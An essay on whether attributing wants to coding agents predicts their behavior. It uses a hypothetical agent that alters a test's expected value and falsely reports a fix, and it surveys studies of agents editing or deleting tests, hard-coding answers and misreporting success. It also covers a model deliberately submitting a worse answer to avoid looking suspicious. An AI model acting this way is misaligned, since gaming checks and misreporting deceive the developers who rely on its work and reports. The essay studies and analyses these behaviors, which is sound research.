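# Intentional-Stance Explanations of Coding Agent Behavior and Their Predictive Value

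## Coding agents, reward hacking and the rival ways to explain them

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code using software tools. People who work with these agents tend to explain their behavior as they would a colleague's, saying that the agent thought the function was broken, wanted the tests to pass, or was trying to hide a hack. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Other explanations of the same behavior sometimes lead to different predictions, so for any episode one can ask which explanation the evidence supports and which best predicts what the agent will do next.

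A hypothetical case helps compare the rival explanations. An online shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, but customers have been paying full price on orders of exactly $100. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The project has a test that checks that the pricing function returns 90 for a $100 order. The agent edits the function three times, but the test fails each time because the fault is in another file, which the agent never opens. The agent then changes the test's expected value from 90 to 100 and reruns the tests, which pass. It reports "Fixed the discount bug. All tests pass." even though customers are still charged full price on $100 orders.

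Real agents have done similar things. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn with a wrong assertion in its tests (an assertion is the line that makes a test fail unless some condition holds). The instructions included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", but the agent inverted the assertion and left a comment defending the change. This case is less clear than the shop's because the assertion really was wrong, and the agent's fault was editing it at all. CAISI, the AI evaluation center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its own evaluation logs in 2025 and found five models editing test files, in some cases to change expected outputs. Such edits were rare across the 498 tasks, with o4-mini's eight cases the most for any model. As for the cheerful last message, *Dependency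 Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* records a 2026 trial in which two agent programs reported success although the tests passed only because the agent had built a stand-in for a missing software package.

### How a coding agent works

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, separates the model from the harness. The model is the trained neural network. It takes in text and returns text, and it never acts on its own. The harness is ordinary, hand-written software around it, and the agent is the two working together in a loop:

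1. The harness starts a history that contains the task.
2. It sends the model the history and a list of tools, such as "edit this file" or "run this command", and adds the model's response to the history.
3. If the response requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the history and goes back to step 2.
4. If the response requests no tool, the harness delivers it to the user and stops.

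*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where each new request to the model repeats the earlier conversation and adds to it. So in the shop episode, the model's input included all three failed runs when it wrote the edit to the test.

Anthropic illustrates its version of the loop with a session that could be an honest counterpart to that episode. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source file, reruns the tests, and ends with a message that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass. The two logs look much alike up to the last edit. Since a run normally ends with a message, only the content of that message can count as evidence.

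### Training with a grader, and reward hacking

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which is training by score. Gui describes the usual setup for software tasks. The builders take a public project, reset it to the moment before somebody fixed a known bug, and give the model the bug report. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model attempts the task, and a grader (the process that scores the output, here a program that runs the tests) returns a reward. Training then adjusts the network so that whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. In the simplest version, if $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the attempt $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ is the score, training moves $\theta$ in the direction

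$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

averaged over many attempts. The score enters as a bare number. A real repair and a trick that earns the same number get the same push.

Reward hacking is scoring well with the grader without doing the intended task. CAISI contrasts what the evaluator means, "update the code to fix the specified issue", with what the grading function amounts to, "cause the code to pass the unit tests". The shop agent exploited this difference by doing what *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists as test-oracle tampering, which is interfering with whatever decides if the code is correct. Agents can also reward hack by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect or switching a test off.

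Researchers draw the boundary of reward hacking in different places. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a shortcut whether or not it works, so an agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another is still a positive case. Shortcuts are identified from the final files, using evidence such as tampered tests and hard-coded outputs, so even "attempts" are judged by what the code looks like. Whether a shortcut has to work also matters for CAISI's cases, because the benchmark restored the original test files before scoring and the edits earned nothing.

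The usual definition of reward hacking refers only to the designer's intention. If we call the shop agent's edit reward hacking, we are saying that it departed from what the developer intended, without saying what the agent intended or whether it intended anything.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a system. The physical stance uses its material makeup and the laws of physics, as when one predicts where a thrown ball will land. The design stance ignores the physics and uses what the thing is for, as when one predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven because it was built to ring at the set time. The intentional stance ignores the design as well. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes treating the system as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it should have given its situation and purpose, and predicting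 that it will act to further those desires given those beliefs. Each higher stance takes less work but is more likely to fail. For example, a thermometer heated far past its range stops behaving like a thermometer, and only the physical stance can then predict what it will do. A higher stance can also add no predictive value. One can say that a thermostat wants a warm room, but anyone who knows what it does can already make every prediction that this desire would support. For Dennett, the choice of stance depends on how well it works, though philosophers dispute whether success also makes the beliefs real.

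### Five explanations of one edit

Somebody reading the shop agent's log could say that it changed 90 to 100 because it wanted the test to pass and believed the change would make it pass. Dennett's method predicts a rational agent's actions from its beliefs and desires, whereas this explanation assumes the agent is rational and infers its beliefs and desires from its action. The explanation also implies that the agent should find another way to get passing tests if someone locks the test file.

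The agent may instead have misread the request, taking "fix the bug" to mean "make the code and the tests agree", or taking the 90 for a typing error. This explanation is as intentional as the previous one, since it attributes the behavior to a desire to do what the developer asked, combined with a false belief. Logs are often not enough to tell which explanation is right. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database component from relying on outdated option names, while a deliberately corrupted test required the outdated name to take precedence. The agent satisfied the test and cited backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

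Coding agents seem to hack more when problems are ambiguous. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on 0.7% of 145 clear problems, but on four of the nine (44.4%) whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Nine problems is a small sample, and on some of them hard-coding or altering the tests was nearly the only way to pass, so even an agent that understood the task perfectly would have an incentive to hack.

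A third reader might attribute the edit to a trained habit, a behavior that stays the same when the reason for it disappears. On this view, the agent changes whatever file makes the failure go away because doing so often came before a reward in training. This is a design-stance explanation. Gabor and colleagues offer another for Google's Gemini CLI, which sometimes deleted the test files after its solution had passed (3.4% of the clear problems). They think this probably comes from training the model to clean up its own test files. Gui likewise calls recent models' searches for leaked solutions a "learned shortcut", though whether habit or goal pursuit better describes current models is contested.

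The frequency account uses how often agents have done this in similar tasks to forecast the next case, without explaining why they do it. The forecast therefore depends on which tasks count as similar. Zhong and colleagues built tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 passed them anyway in 76% of cases when the tasks came from real multi-file projects, but in only 2.9% when they came from a set of self-contained programming puzzles. In CAISI's ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where an honest solution could pass, agents edited the tests only a few times in 498. Someone forecasting the shop agent's behavior has to decide which of these sets of tasks the shop's work resembles.

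Finally, one can look for a mechanism inside the network. Jiang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states that the model Qwen3-8B computes while it writes code. Combined with simple features of the finished files, these classifiers almost always scored a run with a shortcut higher than a run without one on the same problem (0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). A version without the file features can flag a shortcut while the model is still writing. The classifiers detect shortcuts well but only begin to explain them, because an internal state can accompany a shortcut without helping to cause it.

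The five explanations lead to different predictions if the developer adds one line to the request: "Ignore the $100 test. It plays no part in whether I accept your fix."

| Explanation | What the agent should do after the added line |
|---|---|
| It wanted the test to pass | Stop editing the test if it wanted this for the sake of acceptance, and work on whatever now decides acceptance; carry on if it wanted passing tests for their own sake |
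| It misread the request | Stop, if it had taken passing tests to be the job; if it thought the 90 was an error, perhaps still correct it, and openly |
| Trained habit | Edit the test about as often as before |
| Frequency | Edit at the old rate, unless past records include requests with such a line |
| Internal mechanism | Depends on whether the line changes the internal states that lead to the edit, which an observer could check before any edit happens |

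An agent that stops tampering has therefore not shown that it wanted acceptance, since an agent that had misread its instructions and been corrected would also stop. To tell these two explanations apart, the developer would keep the test in force and make the instructions unmistakable. An agent that had misunderstood should then stop tampering, while one that pursues acceptance may continue as long as it expects to gain by it.

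An agent that carries on is no easier to interpret. It may be acting from habit, it may want passing tests for their own sake, or it may not believe the developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that a capable model may recognize a statement about grading in its prompt as a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants to see. They therefore change the model's beliefs by further training instead. An explanation in terms of wants depends on what the agent believes about the grading, whether or not the belief is true. CAISI's agents edited files that had no effect on their scores, but this is evidence against a desire for a high score only if the agents knew the edits had no effect.

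### Wanting the tests to pass, wanting reward, and hiding

People who say an agent "gamed the tests" may be making any of three claims about it, and each can be true without the others.

The explanation "it wanted the tests to pass" refers to an outcome in the project, a test run with no failures. It would be evidence for this explanation if the agent reached that outcome by different means as circumstances changed, editing the test when it could and special-casing the input when it couldn't. A single edit, like the one in the shop, fits a habit equally well.

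The explanation "It wanted reward" refers to the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A model can reliably earn high reward without doing either. The shop episode can't distinguish the two desires, because passing the test looked like the way to get the work accepted. Distinguishing them requires cases where they lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues show one from a training version of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had any safety training. The user asked for an odd number, a block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader. They picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such behavior occurs but is little evidence of how often. Their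 definition also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward as an end from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

To support the explanation "It was trying to hide what it did", we need signs that the agent took account of what somebody would notice, such as a step that makes sense only as a way to avoid detection, or behavior that changes with the chance of inspection. Højmark and colleagues cite such a case from Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos, where a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The shop agent's message is weak evidence by comparison. It truthfully says "All tests pass", and although it falsely says "Fixed the discount bug" and omits the change to the test, a brief summary leaves out most things.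 *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists misreporting separately in its catalogue of hacks. If an agent claims that tests pass but the log shows no passing run, the paper classifies this as a reporting fault, which does not by itself count as reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7's inverted assertion suggests the agent was not hiding the change, since it wrote its justification into the file it had been told to leave alone. Gemini deleted the test files after the tests had passed, so the deletion is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears.

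### Warranted and useful attributions

An attribution is warranted if the evidence favors it over rivals that would produce the same behavior, and useful if it helps someone predict or act better. A developer who thinks "this thing wants passing tests" will look for changed test files before accepting the work, which is the right thing to do even if the true explanation is a trained habit. So an attribution can be useful with very little evidence behind it. A well-supported attribution can also fail to help. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a finding that holds up well for coding may be a poor guide to the same model in conversation. Even within coding, Dennett's method requires knowing the agent's beliefs, so a developer who has no idea what the agent believes the grader rewards can't predict its behavior from "it wants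 reward".

An explanation's predictive value also depends on what it is compared with. "It wants the tests to pass" should predict the shop agent's next edit better than a coin toss. A record of how often the same model has edited tests on similar tasks is a harder baseline to beat.

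## Philosophical arguments for and against attributing wants

A developer who predicts a coding agent's behavior well by assuming it wants tests to pass may still wonder whether it really wants that. In papers spanning twenty years, Dennett argued that a system really has wants if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well enough. He wrote mostly about people and animals, but his examples included a chess computer from the beginning.

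### Why successful prediction is supposed to be enough

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behavior we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. An opponent can't predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, and if the program is good, even its designer can't work out the move from the code in any reasonable time. But the opponent can assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules, look for the best move, and expect the machine to play it. At this point, Dennett claimed only that taking the intentional stance was a practical decision, and that an "intentional system" was one whose behavior the stance helped explain and predict.

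Dennett went further in *True Believers* (1981), which contrasts two views of belief. A realist thinks that asking whether a man has a particular belief is like asking whether he has a particular virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can guess at, often reliably. An interpretationist thinks it is more like asking whether he has style. Dennett drew on both views, holding that beliefs are objective, but as patterns one can see only by using the intentional stance. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his conclusion that any system this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

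Dennett argued for this with a story about Martians who know enough physics to predict human behavior particle by particle but have never heard of beliefs. A Martian and an Earthling listen to Mrs. Gardner's side of a phone call and learn that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and that she wants him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an enormous calculation and can't see how the Earthling managed without one. A detour or a red light would have changed the path of every particle in the car, but the car would still have arrived. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a pattern that is really there.

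A complete calculation of the shop agent's network would give the probability of each word it wrote, but would not show that deleting the test, or making the pricing function return 90 for that one order, would have worked as well as changing the 90 to 100. If the agent does switch between such methods, anyone who relies on the calculation alone misses a pattern, as the Martian did.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of a pattern more exact by borrowing from information theory. A record contains a real pattern if someone can describe it more briefly than by copying it out, even allowing for the cost of listing the description's mistakes. In standard notation,

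$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to copy out the record $D$, $L(H)$ the number needed to state the hypothesis $H$, and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to correct what $H$ gets wrong. Imagine that a developer notes for each of 1,000 runs whether the agent tampered with the tests, and that it did so in half of them. Copying out the list takes about 1,000 bits. Suppose that "it wants passing tests, and tampers when it can't fix the bug" gets all but 20 runs right for anyone who has the task files. Saying which 20 are wrong takes about 140 bits, so the hypothesis describes a real pattern if one can state it in fewer than 860.

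A rival hypothesis about a habit might also get 980 runs right and miss a different 20. Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and he doubted that there must be a deeper fact about which of them has found the real beliefs. His criterion can therefore show that a want is real without showing that it is the only good explanation of the behavior.

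Philosophers have often taken Dennett to mean that beliefs are useful fictions, partly because he once called his view "instrumentalism". According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett came to think the label was "a tactical error" and considered himself a realist of sorts, though not like the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a belief involves a sentence in an inner language of thought. Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A chair's center of gravity is not one of its physical parts, but it helps predict whether the chair will tip over. He contrasted this with the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

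In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett gives an example of a mental state with no component of its own. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a fair description that would help an opponent, but no line of the rival's code contained such a rule. The tendency came from many processes that were each doing something else. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a similar case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though it has no internal feature for them. They don't think language models work much like this program. But if a want can exist in this way, failing to find one inside a coding agent's network would not refute the claim that the agent has it.

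### The interpretationist criterion

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the view concisely in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025): a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

The "if" half of the criterion rules out any further requirement, such as consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being intelligent or sentient. An interpretationist who says that the shop agent wants passing tests is therefore not committed to saying that it is conscious or intelligent. The criterion also applies to beliefs and desires together, so a want can't meet it without accompanying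 beliefs.

The weak point is "sufficiently well", since Goldstein and Lederman's sentence includes no threshold and no alternative for comparison. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) discusses Dennett's later definition of an intentional system as one we can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance. List says this seems to make agency depend largely on the observer, and he asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. His question seems to be an improvement, because an attribution can be useful without being warranted.

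Other philosophers hold that an agent believes something only if it has an internal structure that represents it. Smith and colleagues describe this representational view, but they think such a structure is not necessary for belief, though it may be enough. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief: it should be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other representations, appear across different subjects, and help to produce the output. The last two concern behavior, so even someone who starts from the network's internals has to look at what the agent does.

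### Some want fits any behavior

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Take any sequence of actions $h^*$, however foolish, and define

$$U(h) = 1 \text{ if } h = h^*, \quad U(h) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For any behavior $h^*$, we can define a utility function that $h^*$ maximizes. By this method, even a rock that lies still wants to lie still. Critics argue that if some want fits any behavior, we learn nothing about the shop agent by finding one that fits its behavior.

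Dennett raised this problem himself in *True Believers*, with the example of a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does exactly what such an agent should do. He answered that we knew it would stay put before we attributed any desires to it. The function $U$ has the same defect, since someone has to watch the whole sequence before writing it down, and it doesn't predict the next sequence.

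Decision theorists have a related answer. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that, by Savage's theorem, an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities, which one may call its beliefs. This standard of coherence is demanding, and real systems can fail to meet it. Millhouse (2021) would require that a short program be able to translate the system's physical states into the claimed pattern, which excludes interpretations where the pattern comes entirely from the translation. The formal measures of goal-directedness build on restrictions like these.

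I think these replies answer the lectern objection, but people can still rescue an attribution by adding to it. Someone who says that the agents in CAISI's logs wanted high scores can explain their useless edits by adding that the agents didn't know the edits were useless. That may be true, but each addition makes $L(H)$ longer, and an attribution that needs a new clause for every new log increasingly just restates the logs.

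### A lookup table would pass

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and answers by looking up what comes next. It would converse like a person, so an observer who treated it as a rational agent would predict it well. But it seems absurd to say that it wants anything. Smith and colleagues adapt the example to a table of a language model's answers. Some entries might look like strategic deception, but a detector that examined the table's internals would presumably find no feature that those entries share.

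The usual response to Block is that the table would be impossibly large. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a table of hundred-word conversations would need $10^{100}$ entries, and the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A system that fits in a data center and handles requests nobody foresaw must be using something far more compact, so a complete table can't explain any actual coding agent. This doesn't refute Block, who was asking what is possible in principle, or the view that inner organization matters to having a mind.

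A model could have memorized the published repair for a well-known bug and reproduce it without any of the reasoning we are inclined to read into it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes a multiplication program that consists of a large table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 test cases, we have learned only that it works on those 120. Worden thinks the same is true of large neural networks, so nobody can safely extrapolate from the cases they have passed. That is too strong if he means prediction in general, because Smolin and Wilder predicted capable models' choices fairly accurately in subject areas they had left out when fitting their account. But his example still shows why an explanation like "It wants passing tests" should be judged by how well it predicts cases unlike the ones that suggested it.

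### The words may assume the answer

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then believed their program understood things. He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Words such as "scheming" and "hiding" can lead to the same mistake when they appear in a benchmark's name or in the instructions for labeling its transcripts, because people who use them are already assuming what the experiment was meant to find out.

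McDermott's remedy works for wants too. A researcher can replace "the agent wants passing tests" with "the agent is in state G0034" and write down what follows from being in that state, for instance that an agent that finds the test file locked will look for another way to get a pass. If the same predictions can still be made after the renaming, "want" was a legitimate abbreviation, but if only "it edited the test" is left, the rest of the explanation came from the connotations of "want".

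Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that one can interpret their behavior as that of something with beliefs and desires. He leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that by this definition ELIZA, the 1960s program that turned its users' statements back into questions, could quasi-desire to know more about them. He feels that ELIZA and a modern model differ in kind, and he thinks philosophers must eventually say which beliefs are real. Congdon is right that the prefix "quasi-" sets a low bar. But ELIZA and a coding agent also differ greatly in how well quasi-desires predict their behavior compared with the alternatives, though this is perhaps not the difference he has in mind. ELIZA's short list of rules,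 which anybody can read, predicts its behavior much better than its quasi-desire does, and no such list exists for a coding agent.

### Continuing text and playing a part

On one skeptical view, a language model is still only predicting the next word, as it was first trained to do, and it produces sentences that sound like wanting because people write such sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kind. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether a model's replies are actions done because it wants something, as people's answers are, or are produced mechanically, like a printer's output.

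A model's training objective doesn't settle what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that a model's goal is to reduce training loss (make fewer prediction errors) with the claim that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but animals don't think about that and instead pursue food or safety. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also reject the argument from next-word prediction, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

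The skeptical view fits coding agents less well than chatbots. Developers have also trained coding agents on whether their code passes tests. An edit to a file takes effect whether or not it means anything, so an argument about the meaning of words doesn't apply to it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the shop agent's "Fixed the discount bug" was meaningless and therefore not a lie, but the agent would still have altered the test.

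Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) treating a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A user who regenerates the model's final answer may get a different object each time, each consistent with the model's earlier answers. So the model had apparently never chosen an object, although the character it was playing claimed it had. By analogy, the shop agent could be producing what a corner-cutting programmer would do next, and the wants would belong to that fictional programmer.

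Shanahan and his colleagues point out that this is little comfort when the character can act, since a model playing a desperate person may do as much damage as a real one. The stability of the role matters more for prediction. If the model plays the same corner-cutting programmer in every session, predictions from the character's wants will succeed, and an interpretationist has no reason to avoid the word "want". A role that the model drops after one sentence from the user supports far fewer predictions.

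### Human readers see too much

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", quoted in ACM Queue, warns that people tend "to impute meaning where there is none" in a model's text. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a more specific version of this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, relied heavily on striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as success. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming.

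The best-known correction in that earlier field came from the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who raised a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. When he reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim's signs often copied signs a teacher had just made. Imitation explained the recordings better than the interpretation that had come naturally to people in the room.

This objection is to how people judge, and doesn't show that any particular judgment is wrong. Apes do want things, and Nim very likely wanted the food he was signing for. But we should discount impressions formed by reading a transcript, especially one selected because it was striking. Terrace's example also suggests stating the duller explanation in advance, working out where its predictions differ, and then checking all the recordings. For the shop agent, the duller explanation is a trained habit.

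### Beliefs that change with the context

Smith and colleagues are sympathetic to the intentional stance and use it themselves. In their example, a programmer sees that Gemini "thinks" the project uses virtualenv when it actually uses poetry (both are tools for managing Python packages), so the programmer specifies poetry in the prompt. The attribution takes no effort and leads directly to the correct fix, but Smith and colleagues become doubtful when someone wants to attribute deception.

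The intentional stance relates beliefs, desires and actions, and knowing two lets us guess the third. We usually know roughly what animals want (food, safety, a mate), so we can infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, Smith and colleagues argue, we are often unsure of both. A model's beliefs also depend on context far more than an animal's do. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found that it was very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. When they gave it a far-fetched role, such as a secret agent questioned by the president, it wrote stage directions and nearly always identified itself as Gemini again once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen instruction changed what Gemini believed, while the secret agent instruction only led it to play a role.

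They considered whether Gemini was simply obeying its instructions, and rejected this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" had no such lasting effect. That comparison is weaker than they suggest, because an obedient model would stop pretending when asked but would go on asserting what it had been told was true. Under either reading, it remains difficult to label lies. Researchers commonly establish what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting, and count it as lying if it says the opposite in another, but if the second setting changed the belief, the model was sincere both times.

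The same problem affects the shop agent's final message. If asked in a fresh conversation, the model would no doubt say that changing a test's expected value doesn't repair a pricing function. But that doesn't prove the running agent disbelieved "Fixed the discount bug" when it wrote it, since by then it might have taken the 90 for a typo. Smith and colleagues think coding agents still offer better evidence than chatbots, because agents also act, and their actions can contradict what they say. If the shop agent had opened the file with the real fault, noted the cause and then written the same message, its actions would be evidence that it didn't believe what it wrote.

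Even a false statement that benefits the speaker may not be strategic. Smith and colleagues contrast a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think, with a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, it is probably acting out of habit. In 2025, they suspected that models which alter tests to get a pass are usually more like the dog, but they offered no experiment to support this. The Claude Mythos episode, in which a model submitted a worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious, is harder to explain as habit if the model's written reasoning is a fair guide to its reasons.

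### Who does the wanting

In "The agent wants passing tests," "the agent" could mean the weights, a running instance or a persona. The weights are the trained network itself, which may be serving thousands of users at once. A running instance is the network together with the text of one session. A persona is a character, such as the helpful assistant, that the network plays in many sessions. The distinction matters if the developer closes the session in which the shop agent changed the test and opens a new one. If the want belonged to the instance, it ended with the old session, but if it belongs to the persona or the weights, the developer should check the test files in the new session too.

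Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. *Tools, agents and sycophantic things* likewise applies the intentional stance to a single chat, without claiming that the model as a whole is any kind of person. With this approach, we don't have to find one set of wants that explains both a model's patient tutoring and its impersonation of a pirate.

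Smolin and Wilder tested a version of the question for beliefs. They had a model reason about an uncertain case, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and sampled five separate stretches of reasoning. After each one they asked repeatedly for a probability. The stretch of reasoning the model was continuing accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a single case. Instances of one model had therefore come to believe different things from the same starting point. But answers given after one stretch still helped to predict choices made after another, so the weights mattered too. The study tested two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, on estimates of fact. Wants might be more or less stable than such estimates.

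With coding agents, the conversation is an awkward unit to attribute wants to. When a session grows too long, the harness may replace the early part with a summary, and it may hand part of the job to a second copy of the model that sees only a short brief. If the brief includes "make the tests pass", the second copy got that aim from the brief. If the brief contains nothing about the tests and the copy tampers with them anyway, the tendency probably came from the weights.

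I doubt there is one right answer to whether wants belong to the instance or the weights. A developer predicting the next edit in a session should look at the instance, because its history contains the failed runs and the instructions. Someone deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know about the weights, because training changes them. Readers go wrong when they switch between the two without noticing, for example by finding a want in one vivid transcript and reporting it as what the model wants.

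### What argument leaves open

Chalmers and a convinced interpretationist can agree on every prediction about the shop agent and still disagree about whether its quasi-wants are wants. No log will settle that disagreement, and a developer doesn't need to settle it. More logs could show whether a want or a habit better predicts the agent's next edit. The philosophical arguments can't predict what the agent would do if the test file were locked, but they do help identify what to look for. Under Dennett's criterion, a want must predict what the agent will do when its usual method stops working. Given the arguments about tables and lecterns, we shouldn't count predictions that anyone could have made without attributing the want.

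## Formal tests of whether an attribution predicts

Measuring how well "it wants the tests to pass" predicts a coding agent's behavior requires turning that sentence into probabilities. These are often scored with the log loss. If an account gave probability $p$ to what the agent then did, its loss is $-\ln p$. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. Losses add up over a series of actions, and the account with the smaller total predicted the series better. Researchers have proposed several ways to derive such probabilities from an attributed want, and they compare the results with different rival accounts.

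### Agent models against device models

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of model against each other. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs, like a rule that turns left at every wall. An agent model starts from a goal and works out which outputs would reach it. The two kinds begin with even odds, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, after an observer has seen its outputs $y$ in response to inputs $x$:

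$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the agent models together gave to those outputs, and $M_d$ is the same for the device models. Each is a weighted average over many candidates. For agents,

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x),$$

where $u$ runs over the possible goals, $w_u$ is the weight of each goal before any evidence comes in, and $\pi_u$ is the behavior to expect from a system that pursues $u$ but sometimes errs. The weights have to add up to 1, so anyone who wants to allow for more goals must give each of them less.

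Orseau and his colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device models used only the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. The agent models had the whole map and one of four goals, namely reaching one of the balloons. These are the total log losses for five paths:

| Path of the triangle | Device models | Agent models |
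|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 gives odds of $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1, in favor of an agent. The test also attributes the clumsy path to the blue balloon to an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

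The other rows are harder to interpret. An onlooker might say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", and Orseau and colleagues remark that this impression fades once someone states the simple rule behind the turns. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested, so the result shows only that the rule predicts the path better than wanting a balloon does. The odds also only compare the two accounts, and both may be useless for prediction. For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing evenly among the four directions would have lost only $100 \times \ln 4 = 138.6$, less than either kind of model.

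In a further trial, the triangle changed its destination partway. Agent models with one fixed goal lost 92.1, more than the devices' 64.5, but agent models that could switch goals lost only 30.3. Each switch adds a penalty that grows slowly with the length of the path. The penalty therefore counts against rescuing an attribution by adding a clause to it, a practice seen in the philosophical debate. For example, someone could claim that the shop agent wanted to repair the discount until its third failure and wanted only a pass after that. The claim would have to predict the log well enough to offset the penalty for the switch.

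A trained habit counts as a device model in this scheme because it maps a situation directly to an action. If the habit account and the want account both gave the shop agent's edit a probability of 0.6, seeing the edit would not change the odds between them.

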